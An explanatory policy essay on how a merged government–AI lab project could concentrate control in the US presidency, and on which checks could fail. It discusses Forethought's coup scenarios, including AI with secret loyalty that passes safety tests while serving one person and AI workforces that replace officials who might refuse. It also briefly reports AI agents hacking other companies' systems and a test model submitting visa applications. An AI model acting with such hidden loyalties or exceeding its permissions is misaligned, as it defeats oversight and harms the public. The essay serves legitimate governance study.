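# Presidential control of a merged government–lab AI project and the checks that could fail

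## What a fused national AI project is, and what checks a president

The United States Constitution divides power among Congress, which makes the laws and grants money, the president, who carries out the laws and commands the armed forces, and the courts, which decide disputes about what the laws mean. In practice, much of the restraint on a president comes from the soldiers, lawyers, analysts and clerks the president relies on, who can object, delay, resign or tell someone. Superhuman AI could take over much of their work, because it would outperform the best human experts in the fields that matter for holding power, such as strategy, cyber operations and weapons design.

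Private companies known as frontier labs, led in the United States by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable general AI models. A government that wanted superhuman AI for its own purposes could regulate the labs, buy from them, or merge its effort with theirs. A merger would produce a fused project, in which the state directs, secures and largely decides the use of a frontier lab's most capable AI, whoever legally owns the company. Executive officials would run such a project, since they run nearly everything the federal government does. The worry is executive dominance, in which the president or a few executive officials decide what the AI does and no other institution can stop them or reverse their decisions in time.

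### Degrees of fusion

Governments and AI companies already deal with one another in many ways, most of which fall well short of fusion. These arrangements can be classified by who can decide what the most capable model does. This is hard to see while the two sides agree, so the test is whose decision stands when they disagree.

Ownership does not determine who controls a project. In August 2025 the federal government agreed to take about a tenth of the shares in the chipmaker Intel but no seat on its board, which made it a large owner with little say. At the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, a private contractor employs the staff, but the Energy Department decides what they work on.

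The loosest arrangement is voluntary cooperation, in which a lab lets government scientists test a model before release, or tells officials about a break-in, and can stop doing either when it likes. Under mandatory review, the law requires a lab to submit its model and lets an official hold back the release, much as the Food and Drug Administration can keep a medicine off the market. That is a large power, but it is limited to refusing release. A reviewer could not tell a lab what to do with a model that had passed, just as the FDA cannot tell a drug company what to invent.

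Government direction begins when officials can order a lab to do particular work or to do the government's work first. How much control this gives them depends on how much of the lab's capacity they can claim. A lab that must give the Pentagon a tenth of its computing still decides how to use the rest. An exclusive contract, under which the lab supplies its best model only to the government, can give officials the same control. If the contract forbids certain uses, the lab keeps some say over what the government does with the model. Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon centered on such terms. A lab that agrees to every lawful use gives up that say until the contract ends.

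The most complete merger is a single state-run project. The government holds the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the computers to run them, and the staff work for the state or follow its instructions. The usual comparison is the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb, although private firms did much of the building there too.

A state-run project is fused by definition. Government direction of a lab, or an exclusive contract with one, counts as fusion once the government has the final say over most of what the best model does. Mandatory review and voluntary cooperation don't count, however friendly the two sides become. Fusion isn't necessarily a bad idea, since a guarded federal site might be harder to steal from than a company's offices, and voters can remove a president but not a chief executive.

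### The United States in December 2026

By this test the United States is still at voluntary cooperation, though the official language might suggest otherwise.

The Genesis Mission, which sounds the most like a national project, is a scientific computing program. President Donald Trump launched it on November 24, 2025 with an executive order, the Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), which opens with America's "race for global technology dominance" in AI. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Signs Order Launching 'Project Genesis' to Accelerate AI Science and Research*, Trump told the Energy Department to identify federal computing assets for the mission, including the national laboratories' supercomputers, and to catalog within 120 days the datasets that suit AI-enabled research. The administration hoped to speed up work on materials, semiconductors, quantum applications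 and energy. The government decides what runs on its own machines, but the order gave it no say over what OpenAI or Anthropic runs on theirs. An executive order could hardly do that without a statute behind it, because it is, as Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* explains, a directive from the president to officials within the executive branch.

The Commerce Department reviews only the frontier models that labs choose to hand over. In August 2024 its AI Safety Institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Trump's order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is similarly cooperative. Its prepublication text states a policy of proceeding "by working collaboratively with the private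 sector" (Federal Register, 2026). The order's first instructions concern the cyber defense of national security systems.

The government has also used its buying power. In July 2025, Trump signed an order to keep federal agencies from using AI models with ideological biases, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). A purchasing rule like this can influence how a lab builds its products, but the lab can still sell different products to other customers.

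Two documents of September 29, 2026 need careful reading because the Trump administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. In Executive Order 14434, Trump directed agencies to use that term in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Superintelligence ordinarily means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The law firm Wiley Rein, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), notes that the new term includes everything in the existing statutory definition of AI, which is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by people. That definition covers even a spam filter. Statutes, regulations and existing contracts keep the old wording. Trump also gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a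 legal definition, so the meaning may change (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*).

The other document is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the lab xAI. It followed a series of incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into other companies' systems. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a one-page pact with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. The Straits Times (2026) reports in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* that the companies agreed to have independent auditors assess whether their systems work as the designers intended, and to work to keep their tools from hacking into systems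 "in unintended ways".

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. "Morally binding" is the better description, because a constitution normally gives somebody the power to enforce it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the pact is voluntary. This was deliberate. The vice president spoke that day in favor of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

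On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a body to coordinate federal policy. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, director of the government's personnel office. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, adds Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

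The Force adopted its charter at its first meeting on October 15, which started a 120-day window, ending in mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, members agreed at the meeting to commission a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". They did not discuss new laws or rules. Michael agreed to build a system for labs to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

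*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines for the accord, which came out on December 3. By December 31, 2026, each of the six companies is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. An independent committee of each company's board should also meet by then to review compliance, but the companies promised only to "aim" for this, according to the wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. These commitments all cover the conduct of the companies and their models, not what the government itself does with AI.

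This is a long way from fusion. If Trump wanted OpenAI to use its best model to plan a cyber operation and OpenAI declined, nothing in the accord would let him force it to comply, and its decision would stand, at least for a while. The Force could rebuke the company, agencies could stop buying from it, and the president could ask Congress for a law. He also has older statutory powers over industry, notably the Defense Production Act, but none of the arrangements above rests on them.

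The accord is not entirely voluntary. Stan reports that the Force's leaders have told AI companies that late notification and inadequate correction "will not be tolerated", and a company that sells to the government and hopes for light regulation will treat that as more than advice. Influence also runs from the companies to the government. According to The Straits Times, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. The signatories' position may also change, since the accord mentions future "laws or regulations", and Basu notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start". A statute that made the audits compulsory and let an official block a release would move the country to mandatory review, though the labs would still choose what their models do.

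### Five checks and what they need

A check is an institution or practice outside a decision-maker's control that lets others learn of a decision and block, delay or punish it. Five checks apply most directly to a president in charge of a fused project.

The Constitution bars anyone from drawing money from the Treasury unless Congress has appropriated it by law. A Congress that distrusts a program can therefore refuse to fund it, attach conditions to the money, or demand answers before funding it for another year.

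Courts can declare an executive action unlawful and order officials to stop, but only after someone harmed by the action brings a case. The ruling stops the action only if officials obey it.

An inspector general audits and investigates an agency from within and reports to both Congress and the agency's head. The office can look at records that outsiders never see, and employees can bring it complaints.

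Civilian control is the principle that elected civilians, under law, decide when and how the country uses military force. Congress built it into the Defense Department by placing the military branches under a civilian secretary (U.S. Code, *Congressional declaration of purpose*, 2011). It restrains generals more obviously than it restrains a president, who is the most senior civilian. The law limits the president, as does the duty of soldiers to refuse plainly unlawful orders.

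Rivalry between agencies can be an important check on a president, though the Constitution doesn't mention it. Departments have their own staff, budgets and sources of information, so a secretary who fears losing influence to a colleague has a motive to object and often the facts to support the objection. The cabinet's current factions over AI are a mild example.

These checks work in different ways, but each needs information, time, independent resources and people willing to refuse. A shortage of any one of these can disable a check.

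Information is the most basic, because nobody can block a decision they have not heard of. The U.S. Code requires the director of national intelligence to ensure that national intelligence goes to the Senate, the House and their committees, as well as to the president, department heads and senior commanders. Clayton has that duty as director, but he also chairs a task force that reports to the president and the chief of staff. It is far from clear whether the duty covers what the labs tell that task force.

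A check also has to act before the decision has had its effect. Congress appropriates money annually, and a lawsuit can take months. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* describes a provision that gives inspectors general seven calendar days to offer security guidance to a whistleblower who intends to contact the intelligence committees. That is fast for government, but a team of AI agents can do a great deal in seven days.

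Independent resources are money, staff and expertise that the president cannot withdraw. For AI, they also include computing power and access to capable models. A congressional committee that had to ask the project's own engineers or model whether the project was behaving lawfully would not be investigating independently.

Finally, a check requires somebody to refuse. A court order works only if the official it binds complies or, failing that, other people stop taking that official's instructions. The same holds for an auditor who refuses to sign or an officer who refuses to fire. Automation can weaken this check by removing the person whose cooperation an order used to require.

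In December 2026 the frontier labs supply some of all four. They know what their models can do, they have lawyers, money and computers that the president does not control, and their executives and engineers can refuse. Fusion would bring most of that inside the government. The loss is hard to judge, because nobody elected the labs' boards, and a company independent enough to resist an abuse could also resist a lawful and sensible order.

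## The argument that fusion would put one office in control

The fullest account of how AI could help a small group seize power is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Forethought is a research institute that works on AI strategy, and the three authors consider company executives and generals as well as presidents. Their analysis of heads of state, together with a point of constitutional law, yields an argument that a fused project would lead to executive dominance:

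1. Rulers have always needed the cooperation of many people.
2. Superhuman AI can replace those people.
3. Fusion removes rival AI projects and gives a few officials exclusive access to the best systems.
4. The legal chain of command over a state project ends at the president.
5. The remaining checks lack what they need to act.

The argument doesn't require the president to be plotting anything. In what scholars call an executive coup, an elected leader removes the checks on his power one at a time, often by legal means, until nobody can stop him. Davidson gives the example of Venezuela in the AXRP podcast interview *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). Venezuela was a fairly healthy democracy for decades and most observers considered it authoritarian by 2020, but it is hard to say exactly when it changed.

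### Why rulers need other people

A president who wants to jail an opponent illegally needs an officer to make the arrest, a jailer to hold the prisoner and a lawyer to defend the detention in court. Even dictators depend on soldiers to supply force, civil servants to carry out decisions and a large workforce to produce the wealth they spend. Davidson mentions a case in Ghana where officers took power and later gave it up because so much of society disliked how they governed.

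History also suggests that a ruler needs fewer people than this. Davidson relies on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, whose book *Seizing Power* explains the outcome of military coups by what soldiers expect to happen. Few soldiers want to fight their own colleagues, so most side with whoever they think will win. Plotters therefore seize a radio station and announce that the coup has succeeded. A few battalions can be enough if the rest of the army stays in its barracks. A popular elected leader may have an even easier time, because he can find willing helpers for each step.

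So the premise is true only in a narrower form. A ruler needs some active helpers, and needs everyone else not to resist. In the United States, even that much cooperation has been hard to get for anything plainly illegal. Davidson says American soldiers strongly oppose breaking the law and expect their colleagues to oppose it too. He thinks a president would struggle to get their active help with a coup.

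The narrower version makes the argument more worrying, because AI would only have to replace the active helpers. Davidson suggests that a plotter could succeed with a tenth of an automated force if the rest did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

### An AI workforce

Forethought's coup report identifies three ways advanced AI raises the risk of a coup. The first is singular loyalty, where an AI workforce obeys one leader or a small group ahead of the law or its institution. The second is secret loyalty, where a system passes its safety tests while secretly serving someone. The third is exclusive access, where only a few people can use the most capable AI.

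A president is best placed to obtain AI with singular loyalty. A company executive who wanted the army's robots to obey him would have to hide that loyalty, and somebody might discover it years later. A president can ask for obedience openly, on the ground that the executive branch works for him. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president orders agencies to install AI that puts his directives first and makes only minimal checks for legality. Officials resign and the press objects, but the courts allow it.

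The three authors estimate that by 2030 a leading project could command the equivalent of 5 to 50 billion human workers. They assume that AI does as much useful work per unit of computation as a human brain, which would let the project run 1 to 10 billion copies at human speed. Each copy would work all 8,760 hours in the year, nearly five times the average American's total of about 1,800.

The estimated size of the AI workforce depends on how much computation a human brain performs, which nobody knows. The report's notes use a range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second for the brain and estimate that the AI workforce could do the work of 5 million to 50 billion people. Both ends of the workforce range imply a project running about 10²³ operations per second in total. The larger and better-known workforce figures therefore depend on a brain estimate near the low end, at 10¹³ or 10¹⁴. At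 10¹⁷, the project would have a million copies doing the work of 5 million people, which is fewer than the roughly 20 million who work in research and development worldwide.

Even 5 million copies would be more than twice the federal government's civilian workforce, so the argument about presidents can still hold at the low estimate, provided the copies can do those jobs. Speed matters too. A copy that thought ten times as fast as a person and never slept would do thirty working days of thinking in a day, though the same computers could run only a tenth as many copies.

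Physical work is harder to automate. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to operate and that mass production could bring this below $1, but robots would need to improve greatly to do every job. An AI could draft an arrest warrant long before a robot could serve it. AI would probably replace analysts and clerks first, so for a time a president could do without most of the people who plan and record his actions but would still need the people who carry them out.

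One objection is that AI gives a ruler new people to depend on. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), an analysis of how civilian control could fail, argues that AI raises the state's capacity but leaves the ruler dependent on agents and providers. Somebody has to maintain the models, run the data centers and supply the chips. A few hundred engineers who refused to work could stop a system that had replaced a hundred thousand officials. But a few hundred people are easier to vet, pay and watch than a hundred thousand, and in a fused project many of them would answer to the government. If AI took over the engineering too, the ruler's dependence on them would shrink further.

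The systems might also be disloyal, because AI developers can't yet guarantee that a model has the goals they meant to give it. Davidson replies that a president who wrongly believed his systems were loyal would still use them, and his coup could succeed before they turned on him, which would be too late to help Congress.

More hopefully, AI systems might refuse to help one office take control. Forethought concedes that they won't be unquestioningly loyal by default, since many people will press for government AI to follow the law. Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models is an early example of rules that could lead a model to refuse. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* argues that the document guards against concentrated power in many places but gives too little attention to the dangers of dispersed power. But whoever trains a model can change its rules, and in a fused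 project the government would have final authority.

An obedient model would also stay obedient, whereas many human supporters have lost faith in their leaders. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a regime could save one completely loyal model and keep restaffing its agencies with copies of it.

It therefore seems that superhuman AI could replace a ruler's helpers. That doesn't mean a government would choose obedient systems over lawful ones, and there would be a political fight over the choice.

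### One project and few users

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Davidson and Hadshar identify three ways in which merging projects would concentrate power. They describe the piece as a rough research note. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental work.

A merger would give one project all the competing labs' computers and staff, and it would remove the outsiders best able to catch that project misbehaving. A rival lab has the expertise to notice a problem and a commercial reason to publicize it. Two labs could also supply systems that check each other. Davidson imagines a military robot that runs on OpenAI's model and that Anthropic's model can switch off. With only one project, an auditor would have to rely on tools from the organization it was auditing.

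Everyone else would also have weaker AI than the president. Competing companies sell their best products to get customers, but a single project could keep its best model to itself without losing any. A member of Congress or a defense lawyer might then have to use a model years behind the president's.

The merger would also tie the project more closely to the government. The president has limited time to deal with AI companies, as the note points out, so he could supervise one project more closely than five. Of the merger's effects, this one matters most for presidential power, because without it a single Western project could in principle be a private monopoly.

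But fusion does not have to produce a single project. The government could direct one lab and leave the others free to compete. If it did merge them all, it could let many companies adapt the resulting model and sell their own versions. According to the note, such arrangements are less reliable than real competition, because a government can change its policy of sharing access, whereas a company must share its products to stay in business.

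Davidson and Hadshar also deny that a single project is inevitable. Training costs may push companies to combine, but if AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two projects could split the market and both cover their costs. The government could also get involved through defense contracts and partnerships while leaving several developers in business.

A president also may not need a merger at all. Davidson told AXRP that singular loyalty could be enough, and that the strategy would be obvious even without a brilliant AI to suggest it. He found it "a lot less clear" that exclusive access alone would be enough. The most obvious use of exclusive access would be to work out how to get loyal systems into the army and the agencies. A president who bought obedient AI from five competing labs and used it to replace officials who might object would not need exclusive access.

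Much of the danger comes from automating the government, with or without a merger, which weakens the case against fusion in particular. Fusion would add executive control over the lab that supplies the models, and that lab couldn't refuse for long if asked for a model without safeguards. Several separate labs can each refuse, although Davidson thinks they would be in a weak position to bargain with the executive.

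### The president's legal authority

The unitary executive theory holds that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must be able to direct and dismiss those who exercise it. A state AI project would be part of the executive branch, so on this view its director would take orders from the president.

Davidson, who works on AI, not law, thinks the Constitution was clearly designed to limit a president's control of the army. But the framers didn't write rules for robot soldiers, and he told AXRP that he couldn't be confident the text would outlaw a robot army loyal to one person.

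One objection is that the president's authority over subordinates covers only lawful orders. Congress decides which agencies exist and what they may do. It could require two officials to approve certain uses of the project's AI, or forbid those uses entirely, and a president who ignored the statute would be breaking the law. How far Congress can restrict the president depends on how much of the unitary theory the courts accept.

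The premise is right that the chain of command ends at the president, but that doesn't amount to control. He has the authority to give orders, and today the people below him decide whether they must follow them. Existing military AI follows instructions without making that judgment, and its human operators are responsible for keeping within the law. If the government removed the operators and gave their duty to nobody, an unlawful order would pass down the chain as easily as a lawful one.

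### Whether the remaining checks could act

Congress, the courts and the other checks on a president depend on information, time, independent resources and people willing to refuse orders. Forethought illustrates how a president might deprive them of all four. In its scenario, a head of state cites national security to put all frontier AI under a new agency, and gets exclusive personal access to a huge AI workforce. His party wins landslides with expertly targeted messages, while he monitors the population and brings selective lawsuits against his opponents. He then stages a cyberattack on the country's own infrastructure, blames a foreign power, invokes emergency powers and eventually dissolves the legislature.

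The three authors also describe a much less dramatic risk that seems more likely, which is that automation would let governments use the many legal powers they now seldom use for lack of staff. A tax agency that can audit only a few returns in a thousand can't go through the finances of every opposition donor. An automated agency could, and each audit might be lawful on its own. A court that hears one case at a time would have trouble seeing the pattern.

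But a scenario shows only that someone can imagine the checks failing. This one depends on AI that is far better than people at politics, and Forethought admits that the size of that advantage is unclear. Davidson told AXRP that studies of AI persuasion had surprised him, but he expected AI to become skilled at strategic planning later than at coding and mathematics, because planning is harder to train. The scenario also omits the fifty states, which run elections and have their own police, so a president who captured every federal agency would still have to deal with them.

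This is the least certain of the five premises. It combines separate claims about Congress, the courts, inspectors general, the armed forces and rival agencies. These checks could fail for different reasons, and some might not fail. A court may be too slow to stop a cyber operation but quick enough to stop a year-long purge of officials.

When his interviewer asked for the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States, Davidson said 10 percent and called the number "very made up". He reached it by giving two uncertain steps a 40 percent chance each, which works out to 16 percent, and then said that perhaps his estimate should be higher. The figure includes coups by company executives and doesn't assume a fused project, so it is little help in estimating how much risk fusion would add. It better indicates how seriously he takes the danger, which he put on about the same level as a takeover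 by AI itself.

### The case for a government chain of command

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a state project. In *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he writes that letting a startup develop superintelligence would be like letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb. He expects superintelligence to be, at least at first, the most powerful military weapon in existence, and says democratic societies decided long ago that elected governments should control the military. He therefore sees private control as the radical experiment. A chief executive with such a system might be able to overthrow the government, he argues, and an unelected board would be no better.

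Aschenbrenner calls his argument Burkean, after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician who trusted long-standing institutions more than new designs. The courts, the laws, the Constitution and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained American governments for more than two centuries. AI labs have tried to invent their own restraints, but he says these collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He was presumably thinking of OpenAI's board, which fired Sam Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days. He adds that the army could already seize power, and that nobody proposes to prevent this by giving private companies nuclear weapons.

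Aschenbrenner accepts that the chain of command ends at the president, and that is what he likes about it. He also wants the leading labs to merge, although he expects private companies to develop civilian uses after the most dangerous period. He denies only the last premise, because he thinks the old checks would still work.

Aschenbrenner's best example, generals who refuse illegal orders, is also the weakness in his argument, because superhuman AI could replace those generals. He notes that a chief executive could stage a coup without the staff's cooperation, since AI would by then have taken over most of their jobs. The same would be true of a president whose staff and officers had been replaced by AI, and we can't judge how safe that president would be from two centuries of experience with human officers.

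The nuclear comparison has a similar problem, because a president who can destroy a city with nuclear weapons still needs people to collect taxes, run prisons and guard his office. That dependence may be a large part of why a government monopoly on nuclear weapons has been compatible with democracy. A monopoly on superhuman AI would be different because the AI could do those jobs.

His comparison with private control is stronger. A president faces elections, a term limit and impeachment, while a founder who controls his company's voting shares may face none of these. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how labs use their own unreleased models, warns that companies could acquire abilities that usually only states have, such as advanced cyberweapons, without the democratic checks. The five premises support the claim that fusion would concentrate power in one office, but they don't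 settle whether the alternative would concentrate it somewhere worse.

A president, however, starts with advantages that the chief executive of a company lacks. He already commands the army and the police, and he can seek more power in public while claiming to do his job. A chief executive would have to build a military force or secretly corrupt the government's. That makes a corporate coup technically harder, even if there are fewer laws to prevent it.

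Aschenbrenner described the state project more as a forecast than a proposal, and expected it to be under way by 2027 or 2028. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach (2026) checked Aschenbrenner's predictions in May 2026 and found that most of those about technology were holding up, but the labs hadn't merged, Congress hadn't appropriated trillions of dollars and no coalition of democracies had formed. Some of the deadlines haven't passed yet.

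### Fewer projects, less theft and racing

Another argument for centralization concerns security and safety rather than who gives the orders. If five companies each hold the weights of a superhuman model, a foreign spy has five places to steal them from, and any of the five might release something dangerous. Competition also discourages caution, since a lab that pauses to fix a safety problem may lose its lead to one that doesn't. Aschenbrenner gives the example of a developer who sees ambiguous warning signs and must decide whether to delay the next training run by three months. A single project could accept that delay more easily.

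These arguments dispute whether concentrated power is the worst of the dangers, but they don't deny any of the five premises. They even rely on fusion removing rival projects, because that is how it would reduce the racing and the theft. Someone could accept that a fused project might put one office in control and still prefer it to a world in which terrorists had superhuman AI.

In Forethought's research note, Davidson and Hadshar accept part of this case. They expect less racing among Western companies if there is only one project, though they think regulation could reduce it too. The effect on China is harder to predict. Pooling American computers might increase the American lead, which would give the US more time to slow down later. But China might respond by merging its own projects or trying harder to sabotage the American one.

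They are also unsure whether a single project would be safer from theft. It has fewer security systems to defend and can get government help. But it would be a more valuable target, and if it grew large enough, it might have more buildings and employees to protect than the separate labs had. They suggest the government could protect several labs or require them to protect themselves.

They conclude that centralizing is "probably net bad, because of risks from power concentration", but they are very uncertain and list ways they could be wrong. Perhaps only a single project could be made secure enough, or Washington would fail to regulate several. They also put the chance of disaster from misaligned AI at under 10 percent, lower than many of their colleagues do, and someone who put it higher might weigh the trade-off differently. Davidson and Hadshar worked on both this analysis and the coup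 report, so the two aren't independent.

In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Matt Chessen, a former diplomat, and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, reject both a secret state project and leaving AI to the market. They propose a national program modeled on Apollo, the civilian moon program. It would pay for research, energy and education and spread AI through the economy, whereas secret, centralized development would concentrate power in a few hands. Apollo and the Manhattan Project each cost about 0.4 percent of national output a year, so the civilian model is no less ambitious. Such a program could avoid any loss of rival labs, but it would amount to fusion only if officials also decided how the best models were used. It therefore offers little to someone who thinks the military danger requires that control.

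By August 2025 Davidson thought that a very carefully designed single project could carry less risk of a coup than the present arrangement, because so little now restrains either the labs or a president who wants their models. He still preferred several projects under firm regulation. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes seven features for a project under direct American government control. Aschenbrenner recalls that Congress and even the vice president didn't know about the Manhattan Project, and suggests that the Senate should confirm the new project's key officials. But he doesn't say who should command it below the president, and he complains that hardly anyone has tried to answer the question "what does a sane chain of command look like".

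## President, security council or military command: who would direct the system

Legally, the president is at the top of the chain of command that Aschenbrenner asks about. But an order has no effect until someone gives it to the system and the system acts on it, so practical control belongs to the people who can make that happen or prevent it.

### Five parts of control

Control of an AI system has five parts, and a different person can hold each one. The weights are the trained model, stored in files that someone could copy. The computing power is the data centers that run the model. The standing instructions are the rules the system follows for every user, including whose orders come first. Developers train some of these rules into the model and add others as text that it reads before each task. Access credentials are the passwords and keys that let a person give the system tasks. The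 activity logs record who asked for what and what the system did.

Suppose Congress funds a national AI project and divides control of it. An Energy Department laboratory keeps the weights, and a cloud company runs the computers under contract. The project's director writes the standing instructions, which forbid spying on Americans without a warrant. The White House chief of staff issues credentials, and an inspector general keeps the logs. The president then tells an aide to have the system search a hostile senator's email.

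The aide has a credential, but the system refuses because of the rule, assuming its training works as intended. The aide would have to persuade the director to change the rule, and the inspector general would see both the request and the change. Nobody can carry out the search alone, and any one of three parties can stop it: the director by keeping the rule, the chief of staff by canceling the credential, or the cloud company by turning off the machines. The laboratory could hold back the next version of the model, but it couldn't recall a copy that was already running.

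If the chief of staff also writes the standing instructions, the White House can change the rule and run the search in an afternoon. The inspector general would learn of it only afterward. The cloud company could still shut down the machines, but someone would have to tell it what was happening.

If a military command holds both the weights and the computers, its commander needs nobody outside it. Its technicians can start a second copy of the model, retrain it to drop the rule, issue new credentials and keep no logs. Weights and computing power are the strongest combination because whoever has both can replace the other three parts. The commander could run the search on the president's orders or without telling him.

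Separating the parts among five holders seems safest, but how well it works depends largely on whom the president can fire, because most of those holders work for him. If he can fire the director for refusing and appoint someone more willing, the separation may delay him by only a few days.

### The power to dismiss

Chief Justice John Roberts's majority opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) is the fullest recent defense of the unitary executive theory and the power to dismiss that goes with it. The opinion relies heavily on the debates of the 1780s, when most states had weak governors who could act only with the consent of a council. The framers of the Constitution wanted an executive with more energy and thought only a single person could supply it.

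They also thought a single executive would be easier to hold responsible. Alexander Hamilton wrote that having more than one "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility", since each can blame the others. With one president, voters know whom to punish. James Madison described a "chain of dependence" that ran from the lowest officials to the president and from him to the public. An official the president can't fire breaks that chain, because voters can't remove the official either.

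Accountability to voters is a serious argument for presidential control of a merged project. If an AI cyber operation went badly wrong, voters could blame one president more easily than they could work out how a board of twelve had voted. But they would first have to know about the operation, and a president in his second term cannot run for re-election.

The Constitution doesn't mention dismissal, so courts have had to work out the rule. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court sided with Woodrow Wilson, who had fired the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without the Senate consent that the law required. Nine years later, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, the Court ruled against Franklin Roosevelt, who had fired a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). By law, a president could remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.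 The justices unanimously upheld that law, reasoning that the commission's work resembled lawmaking and judging more than executive work. Congress went on to create many more independent agencies.

The Court extended this protection in *Morrison v. Olson* (1988) to an independent counsel who investigated senior officials. It began to narrow the protection in *Free Enterprise Fund* (2010), rejecting an arrangement in which the president could remove some officials only through others he couldn't freely fire. It struck down the protection for the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in *Seila Law* (2020), but left it in place for multi-member commissions.

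Trump fired two Democratic members of the FTC, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025, saying only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for him 6–3 and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Roberts reasoned that the FTC writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, all of which are executive work. In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that Congress and presidents had long agreed to keep some work, such as managing nuclear energy, at a distance from party politics.

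The president can probably now fire members of dozens of similar commissions at will, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The Federal Reserve is an exception, at least for now. The Service reads *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, as upholding Fed governors' protection from removal, but Bomboy's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (2026) describes a narrower ruling that the administration hadn't let the governor argue her case. The Court also didn't settle how much protection Congress can give lower-ranking officers and civil servants.

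Congress therefore probably couldn't put a board in charge of the project's standing instructions if the president couldn't fire its members. The ruling would allow such a board only if it had no executive power, and deciding what a government AI may do in military and intelligence operations would be hard to describe as anything but executive. The ruling would be more likely to allow a body that only investigated and reported to Congress.

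Congress can still write rules for how a board votes. The Congressional Research Service mentions minimum attendance, supermajorities and Senate confirmation. Suppose the standing instructions could change only with the votes of five of seven confirmed members. A president who fired three opponents would have four members left, and they couldn't change the instructions until the Senate confirmed a replacement. The rule would make dismissal much less useful to the president, provided the engineers who ran the system obeyed it.

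Justice Neil Gorsuch voted with the majority but worried about the power the president had gained. Congress gave the commissions power to make rules and judge disputes, perhaps because it expected them to be independent, and the president now controls those powers. Congress needed only a simple majority to grant them, but a president would probably veto a law that took them back, and overriding the veto would require two-thirds of both houses.

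### The president personally

Trump has spoken in favor of personal control. According to *All Hail the Superior Intelligence?* (Cash, 2026), he said on September 14, 2026 that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Steven Cash, a former CIA lawyer who leads a group of retired security officials, objects that this puts one man between the public and a technology that democratic institutions should govern. Two weeks later Trump signed the voluntary accord with the AI companies, which included outside auditors, so his statement wasn't a complete account of his policy.

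A president wouldn't need to hold any of the five parts himself if he could fire the people who did. But firing people is politically damaging. In October 1973, Richard Nixon lost his attorney general and deputy attorney general in one evening before a third official agreed to fire the prosecutor investigating him. The public outcry helped end his presidency within ten months. Similarly, if different people held the five parts, a president could still get his way, but he would have to remove people in public, and some of them would explain why they had refused.

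### A committee

The obvious committee to direct the system is the National Security Council, which includes the president, the secretaries of state and defense, and other senior officials. Congress created it in 1947 to advise the president. Its members cannot overrule him, and he can fire nearly all of them, so the council would restrain him only as far as he allowed.
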